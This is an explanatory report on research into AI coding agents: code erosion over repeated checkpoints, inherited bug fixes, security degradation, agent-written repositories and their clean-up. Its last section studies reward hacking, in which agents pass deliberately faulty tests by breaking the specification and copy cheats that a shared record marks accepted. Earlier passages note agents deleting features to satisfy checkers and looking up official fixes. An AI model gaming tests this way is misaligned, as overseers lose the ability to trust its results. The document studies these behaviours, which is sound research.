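*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) sets 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. An agent writes a program from scratch at a problem's first checkpoint, then extends it to meet a new specification at each later one. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the code's structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds the first version around Python alone will have to rewrite much of it.

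The agent starts each checkpoint without its earlier conversation. If *x*ᵢ is the specification at checkpoint *i* and *y*ᵢ is the code that the agent leaves behind, then

*y*ᵢ = agent(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ₋₁).

This is a transmission chain because only the code carries over from each step to the next. Unlike in the telephone game, the task changes at every step, and old code stays in place unless the agent rewrites it. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to work with that design in later steps. Hidden tests then check the result.

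### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Erosion is the share of a program's complexity held in its very complex functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which starts at 1 and rises with each branch or loop. Every function *f* has a mass that also depends on its number of source lines (SLOC):

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions).

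Suppose the invented message program has four functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_name` | 3 | 16 | 12 |
| `read_address` | 3 | 16 | 12 |
| `log_error` | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| `handle_message` | 8 | 36 | 48 |

Erosion is zero because no function has a complexity above 10. An agent then adds four branches to `handle_message` to support four more kinds of message. The function now has a complexity of 12, a length of 49 lines and a mass of 84. The total mass is 114, so erosion rises to 84/114, or 74%. If the next agent splits that function into two, with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion falls back to zero even though the program has as many decision points as before.

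Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines).

The benchmark has 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as creating a variable only to use it once. Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that match a rule or are duplicates, and a line that is both counts once. If a 200-line program has 40 lines that match a rule and 30 that are duplicates, including 10 that are both, its verbosity is 60/200, or 30%.

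Both measures describe structural problems in the code, so a program can pass every test despite high erosion, or lack a length check despite low erosion.

### How the code changed

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, it handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches, although one shared function would have been enough.

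Duplication grew by 96% during the runs, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%, so the agents were repeating structures already in their code more than they were adding new kinds of waste. This is the benchmark's closest equivalent to copying a flaw, although the agents copied a clumsy design rather than a defect.

The researchers also measured 473 open-source Python repositories, using up to 30 commits from each project's history.

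| | Agents | Open-source repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The averages are easier to compare than the rates, because each agent step adds a whole set of new features, while a repository step is the gap between two sampled commits and could contain almost any amount of work. Popularity doesn't explain the difference, since hobby projects had about the same erosion as major ones. High verbosity isn't always a mistake. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

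With only three to eight checkpoints per problem, the runs are too short to show whether erosion keeps rising or settles.

No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the new tests counted, and 14.8% when it also had to pass the tests from earlier checkpoints. So in nearly half of the checkpoints where it passed all the new tests, it failed an older one, either because it had just broken something or because an earlier mistake was still there. In both cases, the agent had introduced the flaw itself. The best score on core tests, which cover only behaviour that the specification spells out, was 67.3%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

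Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02), so the data doesn't support blaming the failures on eroded code. Erosion also correlated only weakly with how much that checkpoint cost (0.17). The program's length was a better predictor of both passing (−0.21) and cost (0.50). *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) also found an effect of size. In software that a team of agents built from written requirements, the amount of code predicted structural problems almost perfectly, and more detailed prompts didn't prevent them.

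### Newer models, better prompts and constant measurement

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists several models released since the paper, and they have improved surprisingly little at passing all the tests.

| Model and reasoning effort | All tests passed | New tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
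| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average open-source repository, but every model in the table has much higher erosion. For Opus 5.5, erosion depends heavily on how much reasoning it does. The leaderboard gives only averages, so it can't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

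Orlanski and colleagues also tested prompts that asked for better code. One listed bad habits to avoid, including very large functions and needless checks. It cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the open-source average, and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of checkpoints where GPT-5.5 passed all the tests fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. With prompts of this kind, the agents started with cleaner code, but quality still declined by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average. Only GPT-5.4's code improved over the run.

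Giving the agent measurements of its code as it works has a much larger effect. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave four models a report after every turn that changed code. The report listed each changed function with a complexity above 6 and asked the agent to simplify it. On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, this kept erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. With only a general reminder, GPT-6 Luna ended with an erosion of 0.70.

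Much of that improvement came from splitting functions, as in the `handle_message` example. When the researchers merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for three of the models. Those models' programs still had 14% to 21% fewer branches in total, so some of the simplification was real. The effect on correctness was unclear, and one analysis suggested that agents that also received reports on untested code did slightly worse. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger programs, but nobody has tested this. Their method stops complex functions from becoming the base for the next step, while a scheduled clean-up would remove them later.

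### When agents inherit their own bug fixes

SlopCodeBench has no control in which the agent continues from someone else's good code, so it can't rule out that later checkpoints are simply harder. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) includes this control. It groups 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains. The bugs in a chain affect overlapping code, and nearly all chains have three bugs. In one condition, the agent worked on each bug in a repository where human developers had correctly fixed the earlier ones. In another, it inherited its own earlier fixes, right or wrong.

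| Model and source of earlier fixes | First bug solved | Second bug solved | Third bug solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, human fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5, its own fixes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, human fixes | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, its own fixes | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

Agents solved the later bugs more often than the first bug when the earlier fixes were correct, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves. When agents built on their own earlier fixes, they solved the later bugs far less often. Keeping the conversation from earlier bugs raised the average across all models only from 36.5% to 36.9%.

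GPT-5.5's success on the third bug also depended heavily on whether the earlier fixes were right. The table and the model's rate of solving whole chains (about 23%) together imply that it solved the third bug at least half the time when it had solved the first two, and at most about 13% of the time when it hadn't. With human fixes in place, it solved the third bug at least two-thirds of the time even after failing an earlier one. Part of this contrast probably comes from the scoring, because the tests for a later bug can include some that pass only if the earlier bugs are fixed.

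In 48% of the failures on second and third bugs that Jin and colleagues analysed, the same model had solved the bug when human fixes were in place. Some of these failures are bound to be due to chance, since an agent can solve a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. Where the team could trace the problem to a single file, the cause was an earlier omission about nine times as often as an excessive edit. In the medical-imaging library MONAI, for instance, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. A later fix failed its test even though the agent had edited the right file correctly.

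The flaws in these chains are new, and later work inherits them. Most are things the agent left undone. Some of these omissions weren't mistakes, because tests sometimes require details that were missing from every bug report, and an agent can't be expected to guess them.

### Security over repeated revisions

Vulnerabilities can also appear in code that began without any. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten C and Java samples that experts and scanning tools had found secure. GPT-4o revised each sample ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, with no human edits in between. The average number of vulnerabilities per sample was 2.1 in the first two rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three.

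Shukla and colleagues describe this growth as accelerating, but their averages suggest it slowed from roughly 0.7 extra vulnerabilities per round to 0.4. This slowdown is consistent with a count that eventually levels off, though ten rounds are too few to tell.

Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities and requests for speed led to 124, compared with 38 for requests to improve security. In one sample, GPT-4o removed a length check in the first round to make the code faster. This left the same flaw as in `read_name`, although here the model had no bad example to copy. In the two-state chain, this corresponds to a high *u*, the chance that clean input yields flawed output.

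*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) ran 96 chains of revisions with GPT-4o and reports that security got worse in 28.6% of cases even when the prompt explicitly asked the model to strengthen it. Current agents may well do better, particularly if they can run security tests between revisions.

### What happens to merged code

The decline seen in benchmarks may not carry over to real projects, where maintainers can reject, repair or rewrite what agents produce. It doesn't seem to on the simplest measure, which is how soon later commits change the code. In the 215 repositories that Rahman and colleagues followed, later commits changed agent code no sooner than human code. The reasons for the changes were also similar. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code and 32.5% of those that changed human code.

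Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked 182 repositories for about a year. They also found no significant difference in how often agent and human code changed overall, but the rate of corrective changes was 49% higher for agent code. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines.

The studies may disagree about bug fixes because their methods differ. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), by the team behind the 215-repository study, analysed the team's data in 88 ways and also applied the methods of five other studies. Using Xia and Miller's design, it again found no overall difference, but the extra bug fixing depended on how software had classified the purpose of each commit. The results for Devin also depended on the method. Its code seemed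 to change sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 analyses that treated every line as independent, but in only 3 of the 22 that allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. Agent code may well need more bug fixes, but the 49% figure is still very uncertain.

A revert, in which a project undoes a change completely, is a rarer and more serious outcome. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as human ones and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. They reverted those from the other three agents at close to the human rate.

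Code may go unchanged for reasons other than quality. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that AI-created files received less maintenance than human-written ones, but notes that developers may avoid code they struggle to understand, or that the project may hardly use the files. Code with an unnoticed vulnerability also counts as surviving.

These studies don't record what an agent had read before it wrote a bug, so they can't separate copied flaws from new ones. They do show who repairs the code afterwards. *Who Finishes the Job?* reports that the agent that wrote the code made 69.6% of the fixes to merged agent work. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* attributes about 83% of later changes to humans, but that figure covers all changes to agent-created files, and most of those changes add features. An agent's flaws may be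 harder to remove when the same agent does the repairs, for the same reason that its own tests are weak evidence.

Repair work also seems to build up. In Xia and Miller's data, the odds that a commit was corrective were about 8% higher when agents' share of the project's code had been ten percentage points higher the month before. This is only a correlation, and projects that adopt agents quickly may be changing in other ways too. Review also seems to matter. For every ten-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, agent code changed about 6% more often relative to human code.

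Some of the new flaws in these projects come from people working alongside agents. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined 4,022 pull requests for security problems, including passwords and keys left in the code. Humans had introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked credentials, and automated checks and human reviewers missed 81.1% of these credentials before the merge.

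## A million-line repository written by agents, and its clean-up

In the real projects described so far, people wrote much of the code and helped to repair the rest. A team at OpenAI built a product in which agents wrote everything. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that the repository was empty in late August 2025 and held about a million lines five months later, including documentation and internal tools. Three engineers, later seven, directed OpenAI's coding agent Codex and merged about 1,500 of its pull requests. Codex even wrote the first AGENTS.md file, using a few existing templates.

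Engineers could review a pull request before merging it, but they didn't have to, and other agents did most of the reviewing. By April 2026, most human review happened after the merge, according to Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. A person still had to approve a test of the app before each release.

### Copying and drift

Codex copied patterns it found in the repository, including "uneven or suboptimal ones", and Lopopolo writes that this inevitably leads to drift. Drift here means that the code gradually departs from the design its engineers intended. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) calls this process agentic entropy and the resulting faults agentic technical debt. It also gives another cause, which is that agents write code that is correct locally but doesn't fit the wider design.

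OpenAI's account can't show how much of the drift came from copying, because the team published no counts and ran no control. Sun and colleagues' paired repositories are better evidence that agents copy flaws, but in OpenAI's repository the agents were copying code from other agents, over months of ordinary work.

The engineers also had trouble keeping up with the code. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he hadn't noticed when a colleague replaced the tool Codex used to control the app. The team met for 45 minutes every day to share what had changed. People who have lost track of the code are unlikely to notice drift just by working on it.

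### Friday clean-ups and written principles

At first, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, removing what they called "AI slop". The flaws had already been merged by then, so agents may have had several days to copy them. The clean-up also didn't scale. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer had about 17 to cover every Friday. In January 2026 the rate rose to between five and ten a day, which would have meant 25 to 50 every Friday.

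The Friday sessions did show which faults kept coming back. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) describes how the team wrote rules against these faults so that nobody had to give the same feedback twice. The team added some of the rules to the repository as "golden principles". One is that agents should use shared packages instead of writing their own versions of common functions. Another is that they should check data where it enters the program instead of guessing its format.

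Principles like these mainly reduce copying, because they give an agent a reason to depart from the surrounding code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. A specific rule may therefore stop agents from copying a bad pattern even when the pattern is everywhere in the repository. The general warnings that Sun and colleagues tested were much less reliable.

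But agents follow outdated rules just as readily. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex changed working code to follow the file, and in 17 of those runs this broke the project's existing tests. OpenAI's team had a similar worry about its first AGENTS.md, a single large manual that soon filled with stale rules. The team replaced it with about 100 lines that point to more detailed documents.

To fix this, Xu and Wu added one sentence telling agents to follow the existing code when the documentation disagrees with it. The addition raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The instruction works well if the code is right, but in a repository full of functions like `read_name`, it would encourage agents to omit the length check even if the documentation required one.

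### Rules that explain the repair

When a written principle wasn't enough, the team turned it into an automatic rule. Codex wrote custom linters, programs that check code against rules without running it. They limit file size, enforce naming conventions and control which parts of the app may depend on which others. Their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the fault.

In the invented message program, a linter could reject any function that copies bytes straight from a message. Its error message could direct the agent to a shared function that checks the length first. The agent writing `read_address` would then fix the omission before merging, and later agents would have a sound example to copy. However, someone would first have to notice the missing check and write the linter rule.

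OpenAI's repository had few checks that could block a merge. If a test failed intermittently, the team often reran it later instead of holding up the change. Early on, the coding agents acted on every comment from the reviewing agents, and some pull requests were never finished. The team therefore told the reviewers to lean towards merging and leave out minor problems, and let the coding agents postpone or reject feedback. Minor flaws could then enter the repository and stay there until a later clean-up.

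Lopopolo gives no figures for how well the automatic rules worked, but Wynter (2026) tested a similar method in *Fixed or Deleted?*. The experiment used 25 pull requests to open-source projects with 31 planted defects, many of which broke a project's own rules. Agents either reviewed each pull request without help or received a checker's findings, which showed where each fault was and what the repair should achieve. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept its new feature.

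| Model | Repaired, working alone | Deleted the feature, working alone | Repaired, with findings | Deleted the feature, with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 10% | 69% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 25% | 90% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 35% | 93% | 0% |

The findings helped most with rules that an agent couldn't infer from the code. Across the three models, agents working alone removed the defect and kept the feature in 44 of 45 runs when the code itself revealed the problem, but in only 37 of 135 when the defect broke an architectural rule. With findings, the latter figure rose to 121 of 135. (These counts don't include the compilation check.)

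An agent can easily satisfy a rule by deleting the new feature that breaks it. When Wynter turned off the checker's separate test for deleted files, Sonnet deleted the feature in 23% of runs and Fable in 14%. A team that measures clean-up only by the number of violations left would count these deletions as successes.

Wynter's company makes the checker, which detected all 31 planted defects, so the results show what happens when a checker already has the relevant rules. The checker was less helpful when its findings were incomplete. In one pull request, it reported only one of four broken function calls, and in four of five runs Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Without the checker, Haiku repaired the defect in every run.

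Less precise warnings can do more harm than good. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) gave models warnings from standard security rules. When warned under a rule against running text as code, a small older model fixed none of 19 cases and broke the program in six. The paper recommends giving models warnings only from rules whose fix is local and unambiguous.

### Scheduled agents

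OpenAI's team also runs Codex agents on a schedule to look for code that departs from the golden principles. These agents update a quality grade for each part of the app and open small pull requests with fixes. Another agent looks for documentation that no longer matches the code and proposes corrections. Lopopolo writes that most of the clean-up changes take people under a minute to review and then merge automatically.

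Like the Friday sessions, scheduled agents remove flaws after merging, but they can do so much sooner. If three engineers each merge 3.5 pull requests a day, a bad pattern that lasts one day is present for about 10 further changes, and one that lasts a working week is present for about 50. Not all of those changes would copy the pattern, because only agents that open the affected file can copy it, but removing it sooner still leaves less time for copying. In the two-state chain, scheduled clean-up raises *v*, the chance that flawed input yields clean output.

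These agents look for departures from written principles, so they may overlook a flaw that no principle covers. If every function in a project but one omits the length check, a clean-up agent could even treat the function that includes it as the inconsistency. Agents may also change code that needs no repair. Wynter's experiment included five correct pull requests. Agents told to review them and fix any problems edited code or deleted the feature in 66 of 75 runs. With the checker, which reported no problems, they left the code unchanged every time, but their instructions were also narrower.

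### How well agents repair security flaws

Scheduled clean-up assumes that agents can repair what other agents wrote. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at the software company 1Password, tested how well models repair difficult flaws. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. Each vulnerability had a complex official fix and was recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen that fix in training.

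The models made 6,480 attempts, of which the researchers excluded 400 for looking up the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the vulnerability and caused no other problems | 26.0% |
| Closed it but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
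| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompt gave correct guidance and fell to 15% when the guidance was deliberately wrong. More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, for instance, both models often blocked particular characters in a user's input but kept the unsafe component that processed it. An attack that avoids those characters might still work, and a later agent could copy the approach as if it were a proper fix.

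1Password sells security software, and this was its new research team's first project, so an alarming result would have suited the company. The grading is also questionable because the same two models judged the patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out that, by the paper's own account, the grading missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. That makes the figures unreliable, but missed defects would mean even fewer patches were clean. On the other hand, 1Password later acknowledged that its test conditions may have limited what the tools could do.

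These vulnerabilities were also much harder to fix than a duplicated function or a misplaced dependency, the kind of fault OpenAI's clean-up agents mostly handle. Wynter's results are probably a better guide to those simpler faults. Agents seem to be good at repairing small faults that someone has described precisely, and much worse at fixing complex vulnerabilities. A one-minute review may be enough to check a renamed variable, but it could easily miss that a security patch is fragile.

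### How far to trust OpenAI's account

OpenAI sells Codex, and Lopopolo's post is the team's report on its own work. It contains no flaw rates, not even the quality grades that the agents keep updating, and no comparison with a similar project that had no clean-up. The team also used several generations of models, so newer models might account for some of the improvement. Orlanski and colleagues found that code quality declined when agents extended their own code without scheduled clean-up. Their result makes the drift believable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's remedies stopped it.

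*Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026), an outside comment from the consultancy Thoughtworks, also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Its main criticism is that the remedies concern the code's internal quality, while the post lacks verification that the product does what it should. That seems slightly harsh, since Codex could run the app, reproduce a bug and record a video of its fix. But Lopopolo doesn't report how often such checks caught an error.

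OpenAI acknowledges the largest gap, which is that its team does not know how well the design of a codebase written entirely by agents stays coherent over years. Lopopolo also told Latent Space that the method might not suit projects that didn't start from an empty repository.

### Cursor's browser

Another large project had much less clean-up. In early 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, had hundreds of agents build an experimental web browser in about a week. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents wrote over a million lines of code and that they still needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift.

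The system initially required every commit to be fully correct. This slowed the work, because many agents could try to fix the same typo and interfere with each other. Cursor dropped the requirement and let agents repair errors as they came across them. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin writes that the error rate then stayed "small and constant", and suggests a final clean-up before release. In one later run, a major restructuring left the code badly broken, and the agents got it working again within a few days.

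We would expect a constant error rate if a flaw's frequency leveled off, but Lin gives no figures. Lin's examples are also limited to typos and changes that break other code, which the next agent notices when its own work fails to build. A missing length check doesn't make a build fail, so the same process wouldn't remove it.

It also didn't produce code that is easy to change. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. It estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in code that scores 4. The company sells tools for measuring code quality, so it too has an interest in the result. It measured the browser only once, so its scores can't show whether the structure got worse as agents built on each other's work or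 was poor from the start. Lin, however, reports that an early, simpler version of the browser had a design that couldn't grow into a full browser, and blames the original instructions for that design.

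## Cheating that spreads through a shared record of accepted work

Projects that agents largely run themselves rely on tests to decide which work to accept. If a test is wrong, an agent may be able to pass it only by breaking one of the project's rules, and the accepted code then becomes an example for other agents. Breaking a rule to pass the test is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It differs from the accidental vulnerabilities that agents copy from neighbouring code because the agents' instructions forbid it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how such cheating spreads among agents that can read each other's work. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, and Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

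### A test that honest work cannot pass

The programming problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark built by changing the expected answer in existing tests. In the invented message program, an equivalent test would pass only if `read_name` returned "Mario" when the message contained "Maria". A correct function fails that test, so any program that passes it must violate the specification.

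Vaid's instructions always forbade getting around the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the test. An agent cheated if it submitted code that broke the rule to pass that test.

In the team experiments, each agent could open a file showing the code its teammates submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, a program labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it labelled cheats "accepted" and correct code "rejected". Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes as the fastest and most cost-efficient of the three GPT-5.6 models.

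### The first accepted cheat

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 agents, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to read. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

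Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. Part of this gap may come from differences between the problems, because the teams produced their own cheats. A team whose record contained no accepted cheats may have been working on a problem where cheating was harder or less tempting.

Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting the cheats. In one, the record contained between zero and three accepted cheats.

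| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In all three models, the first accepted cheat accounted for at least four-fifths of the total increase. A team that removes two of three bad examples may therefore gain very little.

Agents also copied cheats much more often when other agents had written them (48 of 84 cases) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). If this holds more widely, experiments that plant human-written flaws could underestimate how readily agents copy from each other.

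Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A true cheating rate of up to about 4% could still produce that result by chance, but the other models cheated far more often. Not all Claude models resist copying, though. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed other models the work of small models that had learned to cheat in training. After seeing five examples from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 73.6% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%.

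### Rejections, reversals and warnings

Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected", though they copied it far more often when it was labelled "accepted". Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate.

Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. This rate is hard to interpret without a matching group that saw no cheat. In other experiments, between 0% and 44% of Luna agents cheated without seeing one, depending on the instructions and the problem.

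When Hu and colleagues showed reviewing agents that a submission had passed its tests, most of the agents let more cheats through.

Noting in the record that the test was faulty cut cheating from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% with Terra, but only from 95% to 81% with Luna. Telling GPT-4.1 that the record was just for information reduced its cheating only slightly, to 80%.

Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early enough. In one experiment where the record had no labels, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did after the same warning about an accepted one. More warnings helped. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

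Where the warning appears may also matter. When an honest agent put a note in the record above its own code, copying barely changed (78 of 84, compared with 81 without the note). If repositories work the same way, a comment next to a sound function may do little to stop agents from copying a bad one that was accepted elsewhere.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also found that early warnings work. In teams of six coding agents, one agent tried to persuade the others to adopt an idea and pass it on. A brief warning in the other agents' instructions made them almost immune.

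### Networks of 256 agents

To see whether one cheat could spread through a larger group, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code, leaving 191 live agents whose behaviour could change.

On the first of two problems, 11% of live agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. When the planted honest agents also posted warnings, 12% cheated after three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

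The planted cheater can't have started all of this cheating. About 21 of the 191 live agents (11%) cheated, but the planted agent had only six neighbours, so at least about 15 must have cheated without seeing its code. Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and tested possible reasons in a separate experiment. Team size alone made no difference, but 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

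The rise from 11% to 30% probably came from both copying and new cheats that agents devised after seeing honest work fail. A network with no planted cheater would separate the two, but all 12 networks had one. Four rounds are also too few to show whether the share would have kept rising or levelled off.

The layout of the network had no clear effect. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, but there were too few networks to tell whether this difference was real.

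The planted agent also never stopped cheating, so these networks can't show whether the behaviour would continue without it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed the source of influence. They studied groups of 50 agents that repeatedly chose between two opinions after seeing everyone else's choice. On one question, adding 35 agents that never changed their minds moved the group to the opposite opinion, and it stayed there after they left. On another, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. A group can therefore stay in a state its members wouldn't have reached alone, but only if their own preference is weak enough for the majority to outweigh it.

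### Where the cheating faded

Cheating carried over to new problems within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The agents in the first group still had the earlier cheat in their context, so they could draw on it directly.

The effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over. Agents that had only the previous agent's notes cheated in 39% of cases, compared with 32% without exposure. With 168 agents in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. Notes can pass on a specific error, as the mistaken advice about millimetres showed, but these notes passed on little or none of the tendency to cheat.

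This is only partly reassuring for a repository. A new agent starts without the previous conversation, so the habit should fade between tasks. But the accepted code stays in the repository, and an agent that opens it sees the cheat itself instead of a summary.

On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Each agent worked on only one problem, so these weren't agents who had cheated earlier and then stopped. The total is about what four of the 12 networks would produce, since four networks with 191 live agents each, counted over four rounds, give 3,056. In those networks, the planted cheat apparently didn't spread even to the agents next to it.

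The same model, in networks of the same design, therefore had a 30% cheating rate on one problem and 0% on another. So the 30% isn't a general rate for large groups of agents, but two problems are too few to tell which result is more typical.

In Papadopoulos and colleagues' teams, an idea also rarely got past the second agent when the first could reach only that teammate, who would then have to persuade the rest. Hu and colleagues found that cheating faded along chains when the tasks were easy enough for honest work to pass.

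### Permission or a ready method

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may read an "accepted" label as permission, a sign that the team tolerates the cheat despite the rule. Or they may simply find a method in the record that works when every honest attempt has failed.

Four of Vaid's results with Luna help to separate these explanations. They come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough.

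| | No cheat in view | Teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| No information about acceptance | 6% | 64% |
| Information about acceptance | 44% | 96% |

The 44% is strong evidence that permission alone can lead agents to cheat, because those agents had no example to copy. The 64% suggests that an example is enough to get most agents to cheat, even when nothing in the record indicates approval. Permission and an example together bring the cheating rate close to 100%.

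The labels are ambiguous because "accepted" also means that the code passed. An agent might avoid a rejected cheat because it seems not to work, rather than because the team disapproves. The audit experiment largely avoids this problem, since the code had passed before the audit reversed its acceptance. The fall from 96% to 68% therefore seems to be due to withdrawn permission or the penalty. The method more easily explains the 68% who still cheated.

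Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, though that is weak evidence by itself. Vaid also measured the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed). The model scored 0.49 when the record labelled the cheat as accepted and 0.35 when the same cheat was unlabelled. The difference fits the permission explanation, but the margins of error overlap.

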